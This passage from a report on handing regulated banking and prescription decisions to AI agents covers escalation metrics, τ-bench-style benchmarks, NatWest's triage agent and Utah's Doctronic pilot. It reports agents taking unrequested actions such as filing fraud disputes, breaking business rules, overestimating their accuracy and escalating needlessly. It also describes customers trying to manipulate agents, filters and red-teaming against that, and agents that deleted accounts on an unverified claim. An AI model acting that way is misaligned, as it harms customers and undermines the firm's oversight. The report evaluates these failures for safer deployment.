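The schemes agree on easy cases but draw attention to different issues. Sisodia's would require more caution for a £40 goodwill payment over an adviser's rudeness than for a £40 refund of a duplicate fee, because the bank can confirm the fee in its ledger but can't easily verify the rudeness. Arora and colleagues add the prohibited tier, which is useful because a busy employee might approve almost anything the agent is allowed to propose. Safin and Balta point out that an agent that can only read records may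 safely work with much less supervision than one that can pay money.

Safin and Balta also distinguish a *checkpoint*, a pause at a fixed step, from an *escalation*, which the agent starts. Code can enforce a checkpoint before every refusal. An escalation depends on the agent recognising that something is wrong, so it suits cases that nobody could list in advance.

Of the five, only Chen's includes tests of its limits. In a simulation with five customer-service cases, unrestricted agents caused an average loss of $302, counting both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. A fixed cap on single actions reduced the loss only to $287 and left the agent about 75% of its authority, weighted by the importance of each action. A shared allowance that ran down as the agent acted reduced the loss to $147 and left the agent slightly more authority, 77%. The comparison favours limits on totals, but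 it is based on five invented cases, and Chen chose the costs of each mistake.

Stettler and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro mainly test whether code enforces the limits and approvals a firm has already set. Tallam has measured the speed and correctness of the central program but has not yet tried the whole design with a working agent. None of this research shows that £100 is a better limit than £500 for a real bank's customers.

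A bank can start to answer that question by replaying old cases from its own records under a new limit. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) did this with 200 simulated refund requests, in which an agent attempted 847 actions. Under a $500 limit, the software allowed 423 of them, denied 312 and escalated 112. Raising the limit to $1,000 would have allowed 89 of the denied actions, but the replay doesn't show whether those 89 would have been right. If a bank has kept its reviewers' decisions and reasons, it can compare them with what the agent would have done to estimate p for cases between the old and new limits before the change affects any customers.

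## How reliably agents follow policy and hand cases over

A bank can replay old refund requests to see how often an agent would have decided them correctly. It also needs to know how often the agent would have kept a case that should have gone to a person. For example, a customer disputing a £40 fee might mention in passing that her son has been using her card. Code can send every refund above £100 to a team leader, but no field in the ledger records such a remark, so a model has to detect it.

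A single accuracy figure can hide an agent's failure to hand cases over. If one case in ten needs a person, an agent that decides the other nine correctly and never escalates is still 90% accurate.

### Missed cases and needless escalations

Two measures describe how well an agent hands cases over. *Escalation recall* is the share of cases needing a person that reach one. *Escalation precision* is the share of escalated cases that needed one. Suppose 1,000 customers contact the bank, 100 of them need a person, and the agent scores 90% on both measures:

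| | Agent escalates | Agent decides alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a person | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not need a person | 10 | 890 | 900 |

The agent misses ten cases and escalates ten needlessly. Each needless escalation costs the bank £6 for a review, as in the earlier example, but a missed case could leave a customer without money she is owed and put the bank in breach of its duties.

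Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into one score. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask a person for help, uses their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), so that an agent can't earn a high score by asking about everything. In the bank's case, an agent that escalated all 1,000 customers would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for a score of 18%.

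The combined score weights the two measures equally, which is wrong for most regulated work. An agent with 95% recall and 60% precision gets the same score as one with 60% recall and 95% precision. On the 1,000 cases, the first misses five and the second misses 40. The first also escalates about 95 more cases. At £6 each, the bank pays roughly £16 for each of the 35 extra customers who reach the person they need, which is probably good value.

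Precision also changes with the mix of cases. In the table, the agent wrongly escalates about 1.1% of the customers who don't need a person. If only 10 customers in 1,000 needed one and the agent made errors at the same rates, it would escalate nine of them along with 11 others, and precision would fall to 45%. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless you also know what share of the test cases needed a person.

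In live service, precision is easy to measure because a person sees every escalated case. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are among the 900 that nobody looked at. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about one missed case on average, but nearly a third of such samples would contain none, so a bank that checks 100 cases could easily conclude, wrongly, that its agent misses nothing.

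Neither measure shows whether the agent escalated in time. Early and late handovers both count as successes when recall is calculated, but in the second Alibaba trial, Wang and colleagues found that handovers worked much less well once the customer had become frustrated. A firm should therefore also record how many messages a customer sent before reaching a person.

### When a model chooses to escalate

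An agent that escalates at its own discretion has to judge how likely it is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that if its estimate is accurate, the cheapest policy is to escalate whenever the probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of a person's time / cost of an error)

Assuming the reviewer catches every error, an agent should escalate a decision when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. If a review costs £6, the agent should escalate when it is less than 85% sure of a decision that would cost £40 if wrong, or less than 98.8% sure of one that would cost £500.

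DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real decisions, including loan applications, hotel bookings and online comment moderation. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been in similar cases. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

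That level was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, although both are OpenAI models of the same generation. GPT-5-mini would therefore act on decisions that were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5-nano would escalate many decisions that it could safely make. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. If a bank switched models, its review queue might double or nearly disappear, even if its policy stayed the same.

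Most models also overestimated their own accuracy, in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case. Averages can hide errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its accuracy was about 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some comments.

Instructions helped when the models could reason at length. The researchers told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation and let them think for longer. GPT-5-mini then made the lower-cost choice in 87% of cases, up from 65%. Further training on worked examples brought Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to nearly 100%, even on a type of decision absent from the training. When the prompt left out the sentence about accuracy, however, the trained model made up a figure and its success rate fell to about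 84%.

These models are small or fairly old, and the best ones of late 2026 may judge themselves better. Either way, the last result suggests a simpler arrangement. If a bank knows from its records how accurate the agent is on each type of case, ordinary code can compare that figure with the threshold, and the agent's own judgement is needed only for anything unexpected.

### τ-bench and success in repeated attempts

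The best-known tests of whether agents follow a company's policy began with *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) developed at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents. In each test, one language model plays a customer with a goal, such as returning part of an order. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a simulated company's database. Afterwards a program compares the database with the correct final state, so a refund to the wrong card fails the task even if the conversation went well.

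Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of solving it eight times in a row. To estimate *pass^k* from repeated attempts at each task, researchers divide the number of ways to choose k successful attempts by the number of ways to choose any k attempts, then average the results over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its estimated chance of succeeding four times in a row is 15/70, or 21%.

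A customer who contacts the bank once has a 90% chance of getting the right result. But if eight customers bring the same problem, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets a wrong result. A regulated firm may then have to explain why two people with identical claims received different answers.

Agents that average 90% over many tasks can have very different pass^8 scores. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 is 43%. If it always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is far easier to delegate to, because the bank can identify the kind of case it fails and put it outside the agent's decision limits. Sierra reports that some models with lower scores are much more consistent across repeated attempts, so the model with the highest average isn't necessarily the best choice.

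In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks and had a pass^8 below 25% in retail. Recent models do much better. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Japanese translations of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 91% of the airline tasks, 85% of retail and 99% of telecom, and stronger models have appeared since.

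While translating the airline and retail tasks, Yano and colleagues found that about 10% were invalid. In one type of invalid task, the customer's instructions didn't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 78% on six airline tasks that the researchers repaired, compared with 28% on the faulty English originals. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks in the first airline test have known faults in their grading or instructions.

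A second fault inflated scores. The test software treated an empty reply as a technical error and, if the error persisted, left that attempt out of the results. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, appeared to complete 93% of the airline tasks, but it completed 29% once the researchers counted its empty replies as failures. Strong models were barely affected, but a bank comparing cheap models by their published scores could have bought one that often failed to answer the customer.

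Most models also did worse in Japanese than in English on the tasks that needed no repair. Part of the gap came from an instruction about output format that caused more errors for some models in Japanese. Still, a bank that serves customers in several languages shouldn't assume that an English test covers them all.

### Banking tasks

Banking has proved much harder than retail. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated bank with 97 tasks, such as replacing cards, disputing transactions and closing accounts. The rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires about 19 on average. Some of the agent's tools are mentioned only in the documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right page can't perform the action.

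In one task, a customer who has lost their wallet asks the bank to freeze a card. Given the card's recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes it as asked would fail the task.

When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents every document a task required, the best result was only about 40%. The remaining failures came from errors in applying the rules, for example where two policies interact and the agent must carry out steps in a particular order.

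Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that GPT-5.5 later succeeded on 37.4% of tasks in a single attempt and on 20.6% four times in a row. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have managed four in a row only 2% of the time, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks it solves fairly dependably. A bank could look for the equivalent tasks in its own work, but four successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 70% success rate on a task would pass four times in a row about a quarter of the time.

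On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best score by 1 December 2026 was 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 were less than a point behind. The best score rose quickly, from 25.5% to 51.3% in nine months, but the best listed model still left the simulated bank's records wrong in almost half of the tasks. These figures may understate what the newest models can do, because Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September and may not have run every later model on it.

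Sierra's description of the failures is more useful to a bank than the score. Weaker agents searched the documents once, at the start, and kept to their first plan. Stronger ones searched again when the customer gave new information, such as that the matter had become a medical emergency. Many models also took the right action and then another that nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while ordering a replacement card. An unrequested dispute starts an investigation in the customer's name, as if she had authorized it. The bank can guard against this by requiring the customer's recorded consent before the software accepts the action.

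Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test with one that counts broken rules separately from unfinished work. The new test has 657 tasks in simulated business software, covering finance, customer support and other office functions. An agent earns credit for each objective it completes, but breaking a single business rule reduces its score for the whole task to zero. Every model Artificial Analysis (2026) tested at the launch in July broke some rules. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of tasks.

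By late November, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives but scored 79.3% once breaches counted, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. The difference of about 15 points is work the agent finished in tasks where it also broke a rule. A firm that measured only completed work would miss these breaches. Counting only breaches would also be misleading, since some of the weakest models had almost none, probably because they did too little to break a rule.

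### Real people in place of simulated customers

All these tests use a language model to play the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how much this matters in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated customers were unusually easy to serve. They gave their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might write only that she needs help with a return. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. People also complained more openly when things went wrong.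 Telling a simulator to act more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like people overall.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had solved their problem. The participants considered the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as successes. Some of this disagreement comes from faulty answer keys. Some may come from customers' mistakes, since a customer can be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. A bank would do better to have an expert read the conversations where the check and the customer disagree than to rely on either one.

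*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried a selection of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts by American speakers of standard English but only 39% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%. The 33% figure is rough because it comes from only 22 people, but the overall difference between the dialects remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI.

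GPT-4o is old, and a better agent may have a smaller gap. A bank still has to check for one, because a customer's dialect doesn't affect whether she is owed a refund. The gap won't show up in tests where simulated customers always write standard English. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, a version of the test that has more varied customer behavior and includes a remote health care setting. It should expose more weaknesses, although its customers are still language models.

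The score also depends on which model simulates the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, GPT-4o's success rate on the full set of retail tasks varied from 67% to 76%. A supplier could therefore gain nine points without improving its agent. A bank should ask which model simulated the customers before it compares two suppliers' results.

Simulation overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded less often with American participants (39%) than with simulated customers (60%). On the hardest tasks, it succeeded in 31% of conversations with people, although it had failed every time in simulation. Some of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance, because the researchers chose them after five failed attempts, which can happen through bad luck. Even so, a bank can't predict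 its live result by subtracting 14 points from a simulated score.

### NatWest's triage agent

NatWest, a large British bank, has published one of the few detailed tests of an agent for regulated work. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that talks to customers who report a suspicious payment. It asks questions, then classifies the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the customer reaches the right team. The agent doesn't decide who gets a refund, but if it sends a customer to the wrong team, she may lose time while a thief is emptying her account.

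To test the agent, the researchers built simulated customers from transcripts of old phone calls and the related payment records. In about 3,000 simulated cases, classification accuracy was 30.6% higher with GPT-5 than with NatWest's older phone-menu system, and 27.7% higher with GPT-4.1. When the bank's specialists played the customers, the gain was 16%. The specialists may have tested different versions of the agent, but the smaller gain fits the other evidence that simulated customers are easier to serve. NatWest reports only gains over the older system, so the share of customers the agent would send to the wrong team is unknown.

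A separate model flags customers who should leave the automated chat, including those who ask to stop or show signs of vulnerability. Its precision and recall were above 90% in every main hand-off scenario, but it was tested on a set of trigger phrases, not on the 3,000 conversations. The results show that it recognises the kinds of phrases its designers expected. A frightened customer may use none of these phrases and say instead that she would rather her husband didn't hear about this. NatWest doesn't say how common the triggers were in the test. They could be much rarer in live service, which would lower precision.

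The specialists also gave conversations yes-or-no ratings on qualities such as compliance, empathy and accuracy. Ratings for compliance and satisfaction exceeded a threshold of 75–80%, which is encouraging for a prototype, but an expert could still fault many conversations. A language model also rated conversations, and it agreed with people on 79–92% of ratings for compliance, factual accuracy and similar points, but only about 60% for empathy and frustration. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time, so NatWest's researchers sensibly suggest that people should check emotionally difficult cases.

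Simulated customers based on old calls have limits that better models can't remove. The transcripts record what customers said to a human adviser, and they may write something different to a chatbot. Old calls also don't include scams invented since they were recorded. The classifications used to score the agent come from the old case records, so if staff mistook a scam for a dispute in 2023, an agent that correctly identifies the scam is marked wrong.

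### Complaints and early compensation

Complaints test whether an agent finds out what happened before it offers a remedy, which τ-bench mostly leaves out. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulation with 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints on the social network X. The complaints are about airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services, so none involves a regulated financial or health product. The simulated customer begins with only part of the story and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. GPT-5 then scored each conversation from one to five for how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process and how fair the outcome was.

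DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged about 3.65 and GPT-5 about 3.6. Because GPT-5 was scoring its own output, the researchers checked the rankings with three other models and compared the scores with human ratings. The largest practical difference between agents was how often customers gave up, which they did in about 4% of conversations with GPT-5 and 41% with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All the agents scored higher for the outcome than for how they reached it. They often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did substantially better when they had all the facts from the start. Offering more money didn't make up for asking too few questions. Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower.

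Offering compensation too early might cost a restaurant little, but at a bank it could leave a larger complaint undiscovered. For example, a customer who complains about a £12 overdraft fee could go on to explain that she missed a payment because the bank had blocked her account by mistake. If the agent immediately offers £20, it may close a complaint worth several hundred pounds, while the records show a satisfied customer and a payment well within the decision limit. The bank could reduce this risk with code that prevents the agent from making an offer until it has recorded answers to a few required questions.

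The simulation offers some support for such a procedure. Written procedural guidance raised GPT-5's average from 3.45 to 3.92 and helped the three other models in the comparison by similar amounts. Examples of earlier cases helped less. All four models did worse with both than with the procedure alone, so longer instructions aren't necessarily safer. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more patient, but each firm can easily repeat this comparison with its own guidance.

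### Customers who mislead or press the agent

Some customers try to make an agent ignore its instructions. NatWest put filters in front of its agent and tested them on thousands of hostile and harmless messages. The filters identified manipulation attempts and hate speech with more than 98% accuracy. Accuracy counts both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless messages as errors, so the share of missed attacks could be higher or lower than 2%. If it were 2% and each attempt were independent, someone who made 35 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ending the chat or passing it to a person after a few suspicious messages would help more than another small improvement in the filter.

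The bank also had staff try to break the agent, fixed the weaknesses they found and replayed the same attacks to confirm that they no longer worked. This is good practice, but it shows only that those weaknesses are gone.

A filter can't do much about an ordinary lie, because the message looks like any other. In the experiment by Stettler and colleagues, the agents that deleted accounts had no evidence of a manager's approval except someone's claim. Better conversation skills wouldn't have helped them find out whether the claim was true. The agent, or code outside it, has to check the claim against a record that the customer can't alter.

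It is harder to test whether an agent will follow policy when a customer pushes back. One of Sierra's banking tasks requires the agent to handle a dispute and a request for a higher credit limit, then refuse a later claim that contradicts the bank's policy. But simulated customers usually give up politely. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages when playing a customer, compared with 15% for people, who were also more likely to call a fee ridiculous and demand that the agent waive it. An agent that refuses a polite simulated customer may still give in to a real one who keeps sending angry messages. Firms could use actors or their own complaints staff for this part of the test.

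### Why small pilots mislead

If a bank tests an agent on only a dozen cases, the results can vary widely from one run to the next. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, built a set of tests for an agent that answers questions about the FCA's rules and should escalate some of them, such as requests for a legal opinion. Two runs used the same small model, the same eight tasks and the same settings, but escalation recall fell from 100% to 50% and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 12%.

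Sarkar also gave the model extra training meant to improve its answers. This seemed to lower recall from 100% to 50% in the first run, but to raise it from 50% to 100% in the second. Someone who saw only one run could have confidently concluded that the training helped or that it hurt, depending on which run they saw. Small differences in software versions or in how the hardware performed the calculations may have caused the difference between the runs.

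The small sample helps explain these results. Sarkar designed about a quarter of the tasks, two out of eight, to need escalation. Recall could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single different decision was enough to halve it. He also wrote the labels himself from templates, and no expert confirmed which questions needed a person. He presents the contradiction as his main result, and it is more useful than a good score would have been.

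How accurately a test measures recall depends on how many of its cases need a person. If an agent escalates 90 of 100 such cases, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%. A bank would need roughly 860 such cases to measure recall to within two percentage points. If one case in ten needs a person, the bank would have to collect about 8,600 ordinary cases to find that many, so it is better to search old files for them. The bank then has to measure precision separately, on a sample with the normal mix of cases.

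Detecting rare, serious failures requires even more tests. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 1%, or about 30 wrong refunds a day if it handles 3,000. Repeating the same ten cases 30 times doesn't give the same assurance, because it shows only how consistent the agent is on those ten.

### From a test score to live service

A bank would not give an agent the whole range of tasks in these tests, so a score of 51% on τ-Banking doesn't mean that half of its customers would get the wrong result. If the bank delegated only refunds of duplicate fees, the relevant figure would be the agent's success rate on those refunds, which could be close to 100%. The benchmark is better evidence against broad delegation, because an agent that leaves the records wrong in half of its cases at a cooperative simulated bank isn't ready to settle whatever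 customers bring it.

The tests are also fairly good at finding ways agents can fail. Unrequested actions, premature compensation and a reluctance to search again all appeared in simulation, so a firm can look for them before the agent serves customers. It is harder to predict how often they will happen. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the conclusions hold. For a bank, those people should include older customers, speakers of different dialects and some who are upset.

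Even the people in these studies were role-playing. They had lost no money, and their task ended with the conversation. A real customer may accept an explanation, find a few days later that her rent payment has failed, and complain to the ombudsman two months after that.

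## Regulated services where software already decides, compared with human review

Live services can show what simulations leave out, because their customers have money or health at stake. But a firm's published figures rarely show whether its software makes better decisions than its staff, since the two usually handle different cases.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a bank's staff settle 1,000 disputes a month. They get 1% of the 800 simple ones wrong and 10% of the 200 hard ones, which makes 28 errors. The bank then gives the simple disputes to an AI agent, which gets 2% of them wrong. The bank's total errors rise to 36, but the agent looks more accurate than the staff, with an error rate of 2% against 10%, because the staff now handle only the hard disputes.

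To avoid this, the bank can assign eligible cases at random to the agent or to an employee. It can also have both decide every case without seeing each other's answer. Someone independent then has to judge the decisions without knowing who made them.

When the agent and the employee decide the same cases and can only grant or refuse, the judge can tell which made fewer errors by reviewing only the cases on which they disagree. If they disagree on 60 cases in 1,000, and the judge finds the agent right in 25 and the employee right in 35, the employee has made ten fewer errors overall, because in each of the other 940 cases they are either both right or both wrong. To estimate how often both are wrong, the judge also has to read a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

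Delay belongs in the comparison as a cost. Let *p* be the error rate, *L* the loss from an error, *w* the wait in days and *d* the cost of a day's wait, with A for the agent and H for human review. The agent does better overall if

(p_A − p_H) × L < d × (w_H − w_A)

If the agent errs in 2% of cases and staff err in 1%, and each error costs £500, the agent's extra errors cost £5 per case on average. If the agent also answers four days sooner, and each day is worth £2, the shorter wait saves £8 per case. If each error cost £5,000 instead, the extra errors would cost £50 per case, far more than the £8 saved.

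The bank also has to follow both groups for the same length of time and count appeals and repeat contacts. Appeals alone are a poor measure of error, because Cigna expected only one patient in 20 to challenge a refusal.

### How far financial firms have gone

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed British financial firms about their use of AI. Sisodia reports that 75% of respondents already used it. Of the uses they described, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but firms called only 2% fully autonomous.

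The survey counted each use once, whether it was a fraud system that blocks thousands of card payments a day or a tool that sorts the post. The 2% therefore doesn't measure the share of customers' cases that software settled. The figure is also old for this technology, dating from when foundation models, the general-purpose systems that include language models, made up only 17% of uses.

The newer industry survey, in which more than half of firms were piloting or using agentic AI, counted firms, so a bank with one small pilot counts as much as a bank that has automated its whole complaints team. The older 2% figure measures something different, so the two figures don't show a rise from 2% to 50%. Firms still mostly kept people in the loop in mid-2026. Mills expects that many could give AI significantly more autonomy by 2030, but that few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.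 About one in five British adults is already open to AI making financial decisions for them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

The most fully documented attempt to delegate a regulated decision is in health care. Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask Doctronic, an AI health company, to renew a prescription. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

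The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, which holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks about her condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If its guidelines support a renewal, it approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply.

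The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. It must refer a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the patient's condition is complex, or Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

#### The drug list and the first 250 patients

The main limit on Doctronic's decisions is a list of about 190 eligible drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

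Despite the exclusion for laboratory monitoring, the list in the agreement includes drugs for which doctors commonly order periodic blood tests, including levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, metformin for diabetes and several diuretics. The memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and includes a proposal to require a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, one of the diuretics. Doctronic's software asks whether patients have had the appropriate tests, but patients may not know the results, and Surescripts doesn't supply them.

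The agreement requires a doctor to review the first 250 patients' renewals before they are sent to a pharmacy. Doctors review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they have been sent, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 reviews in advance. Under the agreement's own rule, if the first 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, doctors would see each drug only once or twice, and in practice they might never see the rarer ones.

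To finish the first phase, Doctronic has to reach 250 patients and show consistent safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the partnership. The results so far therefore come from software that prepares decisions for a doctor to approve, and they can't show what happens once it decides alone. The article also describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, a much weaker safeguard than the review of all 1,000 patients in the agreement.

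#### Five months of results

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors employed or contracted by Doctronic then gave their view. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Software's recommendation | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second would renew | 43 |
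| Renew | Neither doctor would renew on the information given | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

Escalation precision was thus 69%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Escalation recall depends on which cases should have gone to a person. It was 75% (193 of 258) if they include every case in which the first doctor wanted more information, and 90% (193 of 215) if they exclude those the second doctor approved.

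The higher figure is biased in the software's favor. Second doctors reviewed only cases in which the first doctor had hesitated, so their opinions could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, they would probably have questioned a few.

Even the 91% agreement among first doctors does not measure accuracy. If the doctors were always right, 91% of the recommended renewals were right, but if they were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the figure was about 96%. But the doctors judged each request on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent fall or misunderstood an answer, the doctor could make the same mistake, and the true figure could be below 91%.

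The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This shows that the software draws about the same conclusion as a doctor from the same notes. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the doctors had interviewed the patients themselves.

The precision of the 91% agreement rate also depends on the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives a count. If doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the result would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

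A much higher figure circulated when the pilot began. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quoted a state spokesperson saying that the software's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. The agreement puts the figure at 99.2%, which is how often the software and the doctor agreed on a treatment plan in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. They agreed on the leading diagnosis in only 81% of those cases. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and the study did not test decisions about whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

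#### Safety and speed

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its software and its doctors disagreed, and rated the risk in each as between none and minor-to-moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to mislead the system, but the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

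These signs are reassuring, but they come from a supervised service. A doctor checked the software's recommendations before they reached the pharmacy, so a dangerous one should have led to a disagreement between the doctor and the software instead of an incident. Some harms also take longer than three months to appear, and a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not connect this with a prescription renewal. How much a firm can infer from a trial period without serious errors is a separate statistical question.

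Doctronic claims on its web page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, that most renewals take just a few minutes. The agreement doesn't list time to renewal as a benchmark until the third phase. In its early update, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and some convenience for pharmacists.

The state's memorandum contrasts these minutes with the weeks or months that a new patient in Utah may wait for an appointment. This comparison is right for patients without a doctor, and by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. But many patients only need their usual doctor's office to approve a request, and a Utah pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. These patients could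 save a day or no time at all. A fair test would record how long each kind of patient waits now and whether they run out of medicine while waiting.

#### What ordinary renewals are like

According to the state's memorandum, many prescriptions are renewed by doctors who don't know the patient or don't have the full record open. In a busy practice, a covering doctor may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whom their doctors have never met. Critics often compare the software with a doctor who knows the patient and has the full record open.

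This is a fair point, and similarly, we shouldn't assume that every manual compliance review is careful. But the memorandum then describes differences that weaken its comparison. A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's software has neither advantage, and it renews drugs for chronic conditions, for which changes in test results and blood pressure over time matter most.

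The memorandum also states that there is little precise national data on how closely doctors review renewals. Without an error rate for ordinary renewals, nobody can tell whether the software is better or worse than the practice it would replace. Utah could find out fairly cheaply by having independent doctors decide a few hundred renewal requests using the full medical record, then comparing their decisions with those made by Doctronic and by ordinary doctors' offices.

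Such a study would also have to account for who chooses the service. People who renew online may be healthier and better organised than average, or they may have avoided their doctor for two years. The state acknowledges that it doesn't know which. The software would look safe if it served the first group and dangerous if it served the second, even if its decisions were equally good for both.

#### The doctors' objections

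In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the program to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had made the agreement without consulting the board.

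State officials refused the board's demand for an immediate halt the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase, and that patients must regularly see a doctor, in person or by video. This answers the demand for a halt but not the board's deeper objection, which applies mainly to the phases in which no doctor approves the renewal first.

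The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took up that objection in June. It argues that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that the software is safe to use without human review, and that the renewals reviewers questioned are a reason to keep the reviewers. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the software misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. These requirements are sensible, but the published results don't meet any of them yet.

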